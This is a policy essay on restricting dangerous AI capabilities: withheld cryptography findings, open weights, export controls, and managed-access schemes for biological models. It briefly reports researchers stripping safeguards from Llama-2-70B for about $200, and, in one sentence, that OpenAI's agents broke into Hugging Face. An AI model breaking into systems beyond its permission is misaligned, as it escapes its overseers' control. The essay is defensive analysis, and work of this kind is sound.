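On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained why they had withheld research results. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share them.

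The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are adding safeguards so that their models, including those used internally, won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

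Accounts conflict on whether the government asked for a pause. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, but adds that it's unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies hadn't broken encryption but believed that they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 8 December the agency disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), and the companies' joint statement doesn't mention one.

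Official warnings about the danger were inconsistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice the same day described "a significant threat". A bank deciding how fast to replace its encryption would have had trouble reconciling the two statements.

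Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from making them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

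The argument is strong for cryptography because the weaknesses existed before anyone found them, a rival can find them without stealing anything, and a replacement is available. Withholding the details also hinders defenders unusually little. A bank can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, whereas a software company has to know about a flaw before it can patch it.

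The argument for creating a design first because an adversary might eventually create it is weaker in biology. Unlike an existing flaw, a redesigned virus may never exist unless somebody designs and builds it. People also couldn't switch to a different immune system. Research on immune escape can still help vaccine developers prepare.

### Open weights and export controls

A developer that keeps a model's weights can lift a restriction gradually, but publishing the weights ends it completely. Other people can then add what the developer left out, as Evo's history shows, or remove the safeguards. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2024 *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* describes how Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers spent about $200 on computing to remove the safeguards that kept Llama-2-70B, a large open model, from answering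 questions about virology. The centre acknowledged that open weights let independent experts study a model's risks, but noted that a developer could also give those experts access to a closed model.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the R Street Institute describes them as close in capability to the best closed models and much cheaper to use. They trail the closed models by some months, which limits how long one company can keep a general-purpose model's capabilities away from attackers by restricting access. If a specialised biological model depends on secret laboratory data, however, years might pass before anyone publishes an equivalent, and withholding it could remain worthwhile for that long.

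Export controls can delay the spread of a model while somebody still controls the weights. They can stop a company from sending weights abroad or, as in June, from serving foreign users. They can also limit the supply of chips for training rival models. But they can't recall weights that people have already copied, and they don't bind a foreign developer that uses its own weights. Khawam therefore argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

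Governments have tried to apply controls at these points. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule that covered exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins centre had asked the government to consider narrower controls that would cover only models with concerning biological capabilities. It noted that the Commerce Department already had considerable authority over software and data that pose biosecurity risks.

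Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access. That is a serious drawback if the rule covers ordinary models, but preventing open access is the purpose of a rule that covers only the few models that could help someone start a pandemic.

Another objection is that bans can't work. Tech Policy Press argues for restricting open-weight models that fail a safety review, but quotes the reporter Tony Peng's reply that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Peng is right about weights that are already public, but his objection is weaker before publication, when there is nothing to download. A US rule at that stage could prevent an American model from being the first of its kind to spread, though it couldn't prevent a Chinese one.

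The June shutdown gave critics an example. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the directive, advertising access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the directive, but the shutdown probably helped it win customers who worried that an American model might disappear again.

### Does delay help defenders?

SecureBio credits the April restriction with giving defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems, but calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. No one has published figures on how many attacks the restriction prevented, so the argument for it depends on software companies using the time to patch flaws.

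The invented vaccine model from the earlier comparison illustrates the value of that work. Over five years, publishing its weights saved 1,000 more lives than verified access, but the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people was 0.95 percentage points higher. If an equivalent open-weight model will appear in six months, and risks and benefits build up evenly, withholding the weights until then would prevent 950 expected deaths and forgo 100 lives saved, for a net gain of 850 lives. If defenders used those six months to reduce the risk over the remaining four and a half years by a tenth, they would prevent about 855 more expected deaths, or half the total value of the delay.

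Defenders could do less with six months in biology than in cybersecurity. SecureBio points out that biological danger is harder to observe and measure than cyber danger, and that attack has an advantage over defence. It also expects a dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually, without a single clear line. A delay would help most if vaccine developers could use the model throughout. A company that withheld the model from everyone would waste much of the time.

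Critics reply that restrictions favour the firms that get early access. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and smaller competitors had to wait. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The objection is fair, but early access can also protect people who never use the model. A small hospital relies on Microsoft to repair Windows, so the hospital may benefit more if Microsoft has the model than if its own staff do. Giving vendors early access helps less when an organisation writes its own software. Adding 150 organisations helped with both problems, and Anthropic could have done it sooner.

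The other reply is that restraint lets less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic made this argument in a June 2026 post, warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). *The pause Anthropic deleted* describes how the company had already weakened its scaling policy in February. In an earlier version, Anthropic promised to pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle. The new version calls for a pause only if the company's leaders decide both that it is ahead in the race and that the danger is material.

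This argument is stronger against stopping training than against withholding a finished model. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it can still use the model for its own research and keep its technical lead. Pausing training is not always ruinous either. OpenAI paused model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it still has one of the strongest models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later suggested that companies might have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities.

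The argument does imply a limit on how long one company or country can hold back. Lifland and colleagues want an international agreement because they believe that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A restriction by one developer can cover weeks or months of repairs, but not the years that a country would need to build better defences against pandemics.

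### When should a restriction end?

When developers announce a restriction, a guideline should require them to state what would end it. Of the 2026 measures, only the training delay had an end date.

A restriction can end when defences are in place. In cybersecurity, a developer could report the share of serious flaws found with its model that software makers have patched, and how many users have installed the patches. For the cryptography findings, it could report the share of critical systems that have moved to the new standards. In biology, the defence might be a vaccine or treatment that works against the threats a model could help create. That could take years or never happen, so there should be other ways for a restriction to end.

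A hosted model could be released sooner if its mitigations were proven to work. Independent testers would have to try to break the safeguards and fail. In June Anthropic considered Fable's safeguards good enough to release the model, and the government disagreed three days later. If both had agreed beforehand on who would test the safeguards and what would count as breaking them, they could have discussed a test result rather than a rumour.

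The third reason to end a restriction is that an equivalent model is public. The developer should have to show this with the same test that triggered the restriction, and the other model should be available on similar terms. A filtered model on another company's servers would justify a filtered release, but only equivalent open weights would justify publishing weights. A fixed baseline for comparison would stop two companies from repeatedly citing each other's latest release to justify ending restrictions.

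The comparison has to include the developer's other models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use. Opus 5.5 is an ordinary commercial model, so Anthropic now relies on filters to limit misuse that it earlier limited by withholding Mythos. It now requires verification for advanced cyber functions on Opus too. Guidelines should likewise restrict capabilities rather than named models, because restrictions on a named model soon go out of date.

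Every restriction also needs a review date, because the other conditions may never be met, or someone may fail to check them. The date should fall well before rivals are likely to catch up. For a cyber capability seven months ahead of the trend, a review after three months would leave time to change the restriction. A narrow biological model with no close rival might need a review only every six months, or immediately if an outbreak makes the model useful.

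If the evidence is still unclear on that date, the default should depend on whether the developer can undo the release. A restriction on a hosted model could lapse unless the developer gives reasons to extend it, since the developer can switch the model off if something goes wrong. A restriction on publishing weights should continue until there is positive evidence that publishing them is safe.

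## Who should get limited access, and on what conditions?

Restricting a model does much less damage to vaccine research if vaccine researchers can keep using it. Biosecurity researchers use the term "managed access" for schemes in which only users who meet stated criteria can use a model or its most dangerous functions. In the invented example of a vaccine-design model, verified access kept most of the benefit of open release and removed most of the danger. A real scheme would do as well only if it admitted most of the people who need the model and kept out most of those who would misuse it.

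### The bird flu papers

The US government once tried to limit dangerous biological information to the people who needed it, and failed partly because nobody had built a way to do it. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Each group had produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

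That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials planned to give the details separately to scientists and health agencies with a legitimate need for them. Countries with H5N1 in their poultry clearly had such a need, because they could use the results to learn which mutations to watch for.

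But the government had no procedure for deciding who qualified, sending them the details securely or stopping them from passing the details on. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system would be too hard to set up quickly because of complex national and international laws. They favoured full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

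The missing channel was one reason, but the revised papers also persuaded some of the board by explaining the risks and the benefits for disease surveillance more clearly. Still, without a channel, the only options were to publish everything or to publish too little to be useful. An AI developer that started designing an access scheme only after a worrying test result would be in a similar position, and an outbreak would add to the pressure.

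### NTI's framework

The most detailed proposal for biological models is the framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It sets who may use a model according to the model's risk level and whether the user gets the whole model or only API access.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model (code, data and weights) | Who may use it through a monitored API |
|---|---|---|
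| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosting a model therefore lowers the checks it needs by one level, because the developer keeps control of it. For example, a level 4 model behind an API needs the same checks as the full version of a level 3 model. Carter and Butchello would publish everything only for level 1 models.

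A developer can also release the parts of a model separately. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. But anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can rebuild the model, so withholding the weights helps only if training is expensive, which it usually isn't for biological models.

The checks on users accumulate, so someone who needs the full version of a level 4 model has to pass all of them.

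| Class of user | Checks added at this stage |
|---|---|
| Identifiable and legitimate | An automated check of an email address or phone number; an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools; a website or other public source if the institution is unfamiliar |
| With a reason to use the model | A phone or video call, or a government identity document; evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications, conferences or an employer with a relevant mission; training in preventing misuse, if a course exists |
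| With a specific project | Evidence of funding; evidence that the institution supports or oversees the project; confirmation from another person there who knows the plans |

Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the ones DNA suppliers run on their customers. Suppliers often ask for more when a customer orders a sequence that resembles a pathogen's, including signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Lighter checks are defensible for a hosted model, because its users get only a design and still have to obtain the DNA, but they are harder to defend for the weights of a level 4 model. A supplier can refuse a customer's next order, but someone who has the weights can keep producing designs indefinitely.

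The framework has no pass mark, and Carter and Butchello offer the checks as guidance, expecting reviewers to make good-faith judgements. In early 2026, Jaime Yassif wrote for NTI that the organisation would next define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked for something similar in 2024, but wanted the government to write the rules. It recommended guidelines against openly publishing the code, data or weights of any biological model that has a dangerous capability or could easily gain one, for example through fine-tuning on sensitive data. The centre expected this to affect very few models.

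### A small vaccine company applies

Suppose a vaccine company with eight employees in a low-income country wants to use a level 4 model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses. The company is designing a vaccine against a virus that circulates locally, and wants to know which changes in the virus would make the vaccine ineffective.

To get API access, the company has to show that it exists, that its staff are who they say they are, and that it has a reason to use the model. A scientist there could give a work email address and the company's website, show a passport on a video call, and point to the company's vaccine research. If a training course on misuse is available, the scientist would take it. The company wouldn't have to submit a project plan.

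To get the weights, the company would also need to document the project and its funding, show that someone oversees the work, and name a colleague who can confirm the plans. The framework includes a question about whether the project requires the model. A stricter question would be whether it requires the weights, since some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights. The company might still have a good reason to need them, such as an unreliable internet connection or a vaccine design that it can't let a foreign company see.

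The developer would monitor the company's API use. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that even the number and pattern of a user's requests could reveal unusual use, and heavy users could face extra checks. The developer could also screen requests for worrying features, such as a high-risk pathogen, and question the user or refuse to answer. A few interviewees suggested involving the police where warranted.

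Screening for high-risk pathogens would work badly here, because nearly everything the company asks would concern one. Comparing each request with the approved project would work better, since questions about the local virus would go through and questions about an unrelated one would raise a flag. But the framework requires project plans only from people who want the full model. A guideline could fix this by requiring API users of level 4 models to name the pathogen they study and the type of work they do.

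If the company has the weights, the developer can't see what it does with them. At levels 3 and 4 the licence should forbid any further sharing, and Carter and Butchello suggest requiring a signature instead of a click. They also suggest hosting the weights in a protected system that blocks downloads. Under the ban on sharing, a university partner of the company would have to apply for access itself. The ban covers the model but not its predictions, although a list of the mutations most likely to defeat a vaccine could be as sensitive as the bird flu papers were.

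The company could fail these checks without being dangerous. Its staff might use a free email service and have few publications. Its money might come from a local investor rather than a grant, and it might have no committee to oversee the project. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. They would accept a reasonable explanation in place of some documents, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess the information.

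A reasonable explanation is also easier to fake than a publication record. Another organization, such as the country's health ministry or an international funder, could vouch for the company. The reviewer should find its contact details independently, because an impostor could supply a false referee.

### Microsoft and IBBIS

Some organisations already run schemes of this kind. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the company shared the sensitive parts of a study published in *Science* in October 2025. Its researchers had found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA suppliers' safety screening missed them. They worked confidentially with suppliers and others for ten months to improve the screening, and published only after suppliers had widely adopted the improvements.

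Some of the experts Microsoft consulted wanted to publish everything so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to hold details back. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, settled on dividing the data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

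Two of the scheme's provisions would be useful for AI models. Material can be released once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, so it doesn't depend on further grants, but few university laboratories could arrange such funding.

The scheme is the sort of channel the bird flu researchers lacked, and *Science* accepted it. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. But the scheme covers the data and code from one study, which approved scientists can presumably copy. A company hosting a popular model would have to handle many more applicants and monitor what they do afterwards.

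### Access for vaccine researchers

CEPI, the vaccine funder, has committed to a platform that would give broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools, according to Carter and Butchello. CEPI is well placed to run such a platform because it already knows many of the scientists. A platform built around a common funder or purpose can treat sponsorship as evidence that a user is legitimate. This could help the small company in the example if CEPI had funded it.

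Cherian and Hebbeler, who work on biosecurity at CEPI, promise equitable access to any AI tool that CEPI supports. They don't give criteria for admission, so it isn't clear whether a company that CEPI has never funded would get access.

An international platform also has legal problems that a national one can avoid. An unnamed international vaccine collaboration told Carter and Butchello that its models might combine pathogen data with human genetic data and other people's intellectual property, which are all subject to different rules. Export controls might prevent it from sharing some models. It also worried about its liability as a funder.

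### Company access programmes

AI companies have moved faster. OpenAI's earlier scheme offered selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

OpenAI now has at least two limited-access programmes. One, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development and public health work.

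The conditions are demanding for a small organisation. OpenAI expects customers to have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If someone uses the access in breach of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from any resulting third-party claims. A drug company with a legal department can accept this liability fairly easily, but a single claim could bankrupt a company with eight employees.

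The other programme covers GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for approved business customers in the United States, and listed Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher among the organisations OpenAI was working with. OpenAI's *Request access* adds that the research must have a clear public benefit, that only individuals with a defined need may use the model, and that applicants must pass a government identity check.

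OpenAI then widened access in stages. In May, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. From September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories, but its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits this to laboratories at American universities. University laboratories elsewhere apparently have to apply through a business agreement, so the poorest laboratories may be charged the most.

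OpenAI also promises that approved organisations will continue to get the latest Rosalind models. This is convenient for customers, but it means that approval for one model can carry over to a more dangerous one. An organisation approved in April could have received the model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) in June and its successor in October. However, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access as one safeguard alongside limits on the model's behaviour.

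Other companies divide access differently. Anthropic lets vetted life scientists apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Carter and Butchello, Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 to anyone through a server, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Under that rule, a university could get the weights but the small vaccine company could not, however carefully it had planned its project. This makes sense for protecting Google's commercial interests, but commercial status is a poor measure of whether someone is dangerous.

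Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, restricts only certain requests to its service. Scientists who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences fill in a short form, and Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says approval may take up to 30 days. Most users are unaffected, but virologists still have to wait for approval.

### Do the schemes work?

None of these organisations seems to have published the number of biologists it has admitted or refused, or any evaluation of whether its checks stop misuse. The programmes are new, and a company may not want to tell attackers how its checks perform. But without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a programme is admitting the right people, or even whether anyone uses it.

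Schemes for sharing confidential data show that it's possible to publish more about requests for access. The US government has a standard process for researchers who want restricted federal statistics, with time limits for reviewing applications. The *2025 SAP Annual Report* from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics, counts 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since the process began in December 2022. Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, goes further. Its *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists refused requests by data owner and topic, along with the reason.

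Numbers like these can reveal that an access scheme gives few people access in practice. Since October 2025, European researchers have been able to request internal data from large technology platforms under EU law. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying in May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had yet obtained access. The official thought the process was improving. If managed access to a vaccine model had a similar record, the model would have been withheld from everyone.

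AI developers could publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals by country and type of institution, the typical waiting time, and how many users they later suspended. Those figures would show whether legitimate users get access, but not whether attackers do. To check, a developer could hire testers to apply under false identities and count how many it approves.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

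Vetting can't reveal everything about a person's intentions, and people change after they are approved. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security therefore recommends close monitoring of highly dual-use models even when all the users are legitimate. Vetting also covers only the applicant, so a thief with the applicant's password or an AI agent running under the account looks like an approved user.

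A developer that hosts the model can limit this damage by requiring a second form of identification at each login, flagging a sudden change in a user's requests, and closing the account. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that an API with basic checks would also make it harder for language models and other bots to use biological tools.

The risk is much greater with weights, because someone could steal any of the copies. Suppose that 50 organisations hold the weights and that each has a 1% chance per year of losing them to a hacker or a dishonest employee. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is about 39% in the first year and 92% over five years. With five organisations, it is about 5% in the first year and 22% over five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer could have good reason to limit the weights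 to a handful of organisations even if it gives hundreds API access.

A leak can also harm users who had nothing to do with it. Carter and Butchello cite UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, as an example of managed access. Its committee checks whether applicants are genuine researchers. After a data breach at UK Biobank in March 2026, a British surgical training body suspended some of its own data releases, according to JCST's *Data requests*. If one vaccine laboratory leaked a model, developers of other models might similarly suspend access to theirs. A guideline could discourage this by asking developers to suspend access only for the users and functions connected with a breach.

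### Who pays?

University laboratories seldom have the money or staff to run an access scheme. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about fees for hosting and for lawyers to draft licences. Someone also has to check applicants, even after the student who built the model has graduated. Many laboratories can manage to check email addresses for a level 2 model, but levels 3 and 4 require continuing support.

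Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for shared platforms where none exist. A platform could handle the checks, licences and monitoring for many models at once. It might also attract users with no interest in biosecurity, by making models easier to run and compare. Published weights are of little use to people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model, so a free API could reach more scientists than an open release.

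The American national laboratories in their study already had the computers, lawyers and staff to do this. But scientists in other countries might not trust a platform run by the US government. One interviewee added that some researchers may not want to identify themselves because they fear their interests could make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts. Having an international organisation run the platform might reduce the distrust, and strictly limiting who can see users' details might reduce the fear of being targeted.

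### Peer review

Managed access can make research difficult to publish. Most journals and many funders expect scientists to share their data and tools so that others can check the results. Several developers told Carter and Butchello that they had to negotiate with publishers over what to withhold. A US laboratory with an unusually detailed model of how epidemics spread does not share the model, but briefs government agencies on the results. It found very few journals that would publish the work on those terms.

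Carter and Butchello would count peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for access. A journal could ask the developer to give two or three reviewers temporary accounts on the hosted model. The reviewers would need to run their own tests, because a developer who chose the examples could hide the model's failures. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so the journal would have to verify their identities itself and vouch for them to the developer.

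The journal might need more than API access, for example if a dispute was about how the developer had trained the model. A reviewer could then examine the code and weights on the developer's premises or in a protected system. This is slower than downloading them, but level 4 models should be rare enough for journals to manage.

### Access during an outbreak

A 30-day review is inconvenient in an ordinary year, but in an outbreak it would use up almost a third of the 100 days in which CEPI hopes to have a vaccine ready. Many applications would also arrive just when the experts who review them were busiest.

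Suspending the checks in an emergency, as the 2024 US policy on pathogen research allowed, would be a mistake for a level 4 model, because an attacker could easily pose as a scientist responding to an outbreak, and a rushed reviewer would probably believe the claim.

It would be safer to do most of the checks beforehand. Public health laboratories and vaccine developers in many countries could complete them and keep accounts that they rarely use. An AI developer could test the arrangement once a year by asking a few account holders to log in and run a harmless task.

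Some scientists who become important in an outbreak, often because it started near them, won't be on any list of approved users. After a video call, and once a known health agency has vouched for them, the developer could give them provisional access to the hosted model, perhaps within a day, but should not give them the weights. The developer could limit that access to work on the virus causing the outbreak and end it after two weeks unless the scientist has passed the full checks.

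The government can also interrupt access, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models. A similar order during an outbreak could cut off vaccine developers abroad. Agencies could reduce that risk by issuing export licences for approved laboratories in advance.

### Conditions for a guideline

The existing schemes and their weaknesses suggest seven conditions for access to models with the most dangerous biological capabilities. Most can be less strict for users of a hosted model than for recipients of its weights.

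| Condition | Hosted model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Verified identity and affiliation, with alternatives for people who lack the usual documents | The same, plus confirmation from someone the reviewer contacts independently |
| Purpose | A named pathogen and type of work | A specific project that the hosted model can't support |
| Security | Individual accounts, strong login checks and notice of any suspected breach within 24 hours | A protected system that blocks downloads, or an inspection of the user's own security |
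| Logging | The developer records requests and reviews unusual ones | The user keeps records and accepts audits |
| Onward sharing | None; colleagues apply for their own accounts | None; only a named team may use the copy |
| Expiry | Access ends with the project or after a year, unless the user renews it | The same, and the user confirms that it has deleted every copy |
| Appeal | Reasons for a refusal and a second review by somebody new | The same |

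The purpose and logging conditions could reveal commercial secrets. A company's requests may show which vaccine it is designing, and the developer reading them might sell services to the company's competitors. The guideline should limit who can read the logs and how long the developer keeps them, and allow their use only for safety. Otherwise some companies will use an open-weight model with no safeguards instead.

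An expiry date on access is useful because staff leave, projects change and models improve. Renewal can be quick if nothing has changed, but approval shouldn't carry over to a model at a higher risk level without a new check. When users have a copy of the weights, expiry depends mainly on trust because the developer can't prove that they have deleted every copy, which is another reason to prefer a protected system.

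Existing schemes neglect appeals more than any other condition. OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and its terms provide no way to challenge the decision. A developer needs to act immediately when it suspects misuse, and explaining what raised its suspicion can sometimes help attackers avoid detection next time. But it could still tell the user which condition was in doubt and what evidence would settle it. If the small vaccine company lost access because it had used an unfamiliar email address, a second reviewer could restore access in a few days, whereas without an appeal the company might have to abandon the project.

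## Who should decide, and should the guidance be binding?

Developers make nearly all the decisions described so far, from setting thresholds to ending restrictions. A government could leave these decisions with developers and offer advice, or give some of the decisions to another body and make its decisions binding. SecureBio lists "who is empowered to declare that a threshold has been crossed" among the questions policymakers still have to settle.

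### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Expertise | Incentives | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best, but a university laboratory may know little about biosecurity | Gains revenue or publications from a release | Days | To owners and customers, or to an employer and funders |
| Independent evaluator | Can compare many developers' models, if they give it access | Wants repeat business if developers pay it | Weeks | To its clients, unless a government licenses it |
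| Institutional review body | Knows the scientists and the biology, but seldom AI | Shares the institution's interest in grants and publications | Weeks or months | To the institution and its funders |
| Government agency | Can use classified intelligence, but struggles to hire testers | Gets more blame for a disaster than for a vaccine that arrives late | Months, unless a law sets a deadline | To courts, legislators and voters, if it publishes its reasons |

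David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, would leave safety to developers. He suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears of AI harming people were overblown and becoming "a panic". Developers have the best information, but they also have the most to gain from a release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. It has since sold them, and the new shareholders may object to a long delay.

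Outside evaluators don't profit from the release itself, but they work largely on the developer's terms. SecureBio notes that access varies by company, that developers often define the scope of the tests, and that no rule requires them to act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) defends some of this flexibility. It suggests that developers choose the timing and depth of assessments most likely to produce a meaningful result, and that some assessors only check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. This saves effort, but a company that expects bad results could ask for a shallow check.

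A university's review committee can act earlier than an evaluator because it sees a project before there is a model to test. But its members may find it awkward to block a colleague's grant, and a committee used to reviewing pathogen experiments might not know what a new training dataset would let a model do.

Government agencies can compel every developer in a country to cooperate, but they lack testers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that testing expertise has increasingly moved to the private sector. It adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued on one date is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. Any other decision-maker would face these last two problems too.

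Different bodies can share the work. American drug regulators decide whether to approve a medicine largely on the basis of trials that the manufacturer pays for but that must follow government rules. An AI agency could similarly set the tests, let outside evaluators run them, and make the decision itself.

### Reviewing biological models

Bloomfield and colleagues would have a federal agency decide about two kinds of biological model. The first is models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on very large quantities of biological data. The second is models trained with less computing power but on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to cause a pandemic. Probably no biological model had reached 10²⁶ operations when they wrote in 2024, so at first the agency would have reviewed only the models trained on sensitive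 data.

Officials would set the thresholds in advance. They tend to be cautious, since a legislator is more likely to hold a hearing about a pandemic than about a vaccine that was delayed by a year. The proposal's presumption of openness would help to counteract that caution. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with federal grants. Bloomfield and colleagues compare this with medical research, where society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect the people they experiment on.

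But by the time the agency acted, the laboratory would have spent its money, a student might need the paper to graduate, and thieves could steal the weights. A review before training would avoid much of this. INHR suggests that governments consider biosecurity risk assessments before anyone develops a biological model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which endorsed INHR's recommendations, had already proposed "review-based" assessments, which don't test a model's outputs. It suggested using them to identify which models need testing. Because these assessments don't require outputs, an institution's review body could presumably apply them to a plan to train a model.

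A reviewer can learn a lot from a project plan. The proposal for EVEscape, a model that forecasts how viruses escape immunity, would have revealed its main dual-use capability in the first paragraph. At that stage a laboratory can still budget for a server or leave out a dataset, and both are much harder after training. But a plan can't reveal a capability the developers don't expect, so an early review can't replace the test before release. It could make the test faster, because the testers would already know what to look for.

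### Checking the largest companies

SecureBio's proposal relies on incentives. The federal government would require an independent test of biological capabilities for any model that it buys or uses. It would also give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit their models for testing and address the risks found. Without the requirement to address risks, a company could get legal protection by paying for a test and ignoring the result.

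Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, would create a new kind of private auditor called an independent verification organisation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that, under the first bill, the Commerce Department would license these organisations to judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. Another auditor would certify that the company follows the plan, and the department would intervene only if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This would close a gap in California's law, which penalises a company for breaking its own framework but lets it write a weak one. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of a voluntary version, in which companies that pass would earn a seal of approval.

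Private auditors may not be the best choice for an industry as small as frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than private auditing. An auditor with five possible clients would lose a large part of its market by offending one of them.

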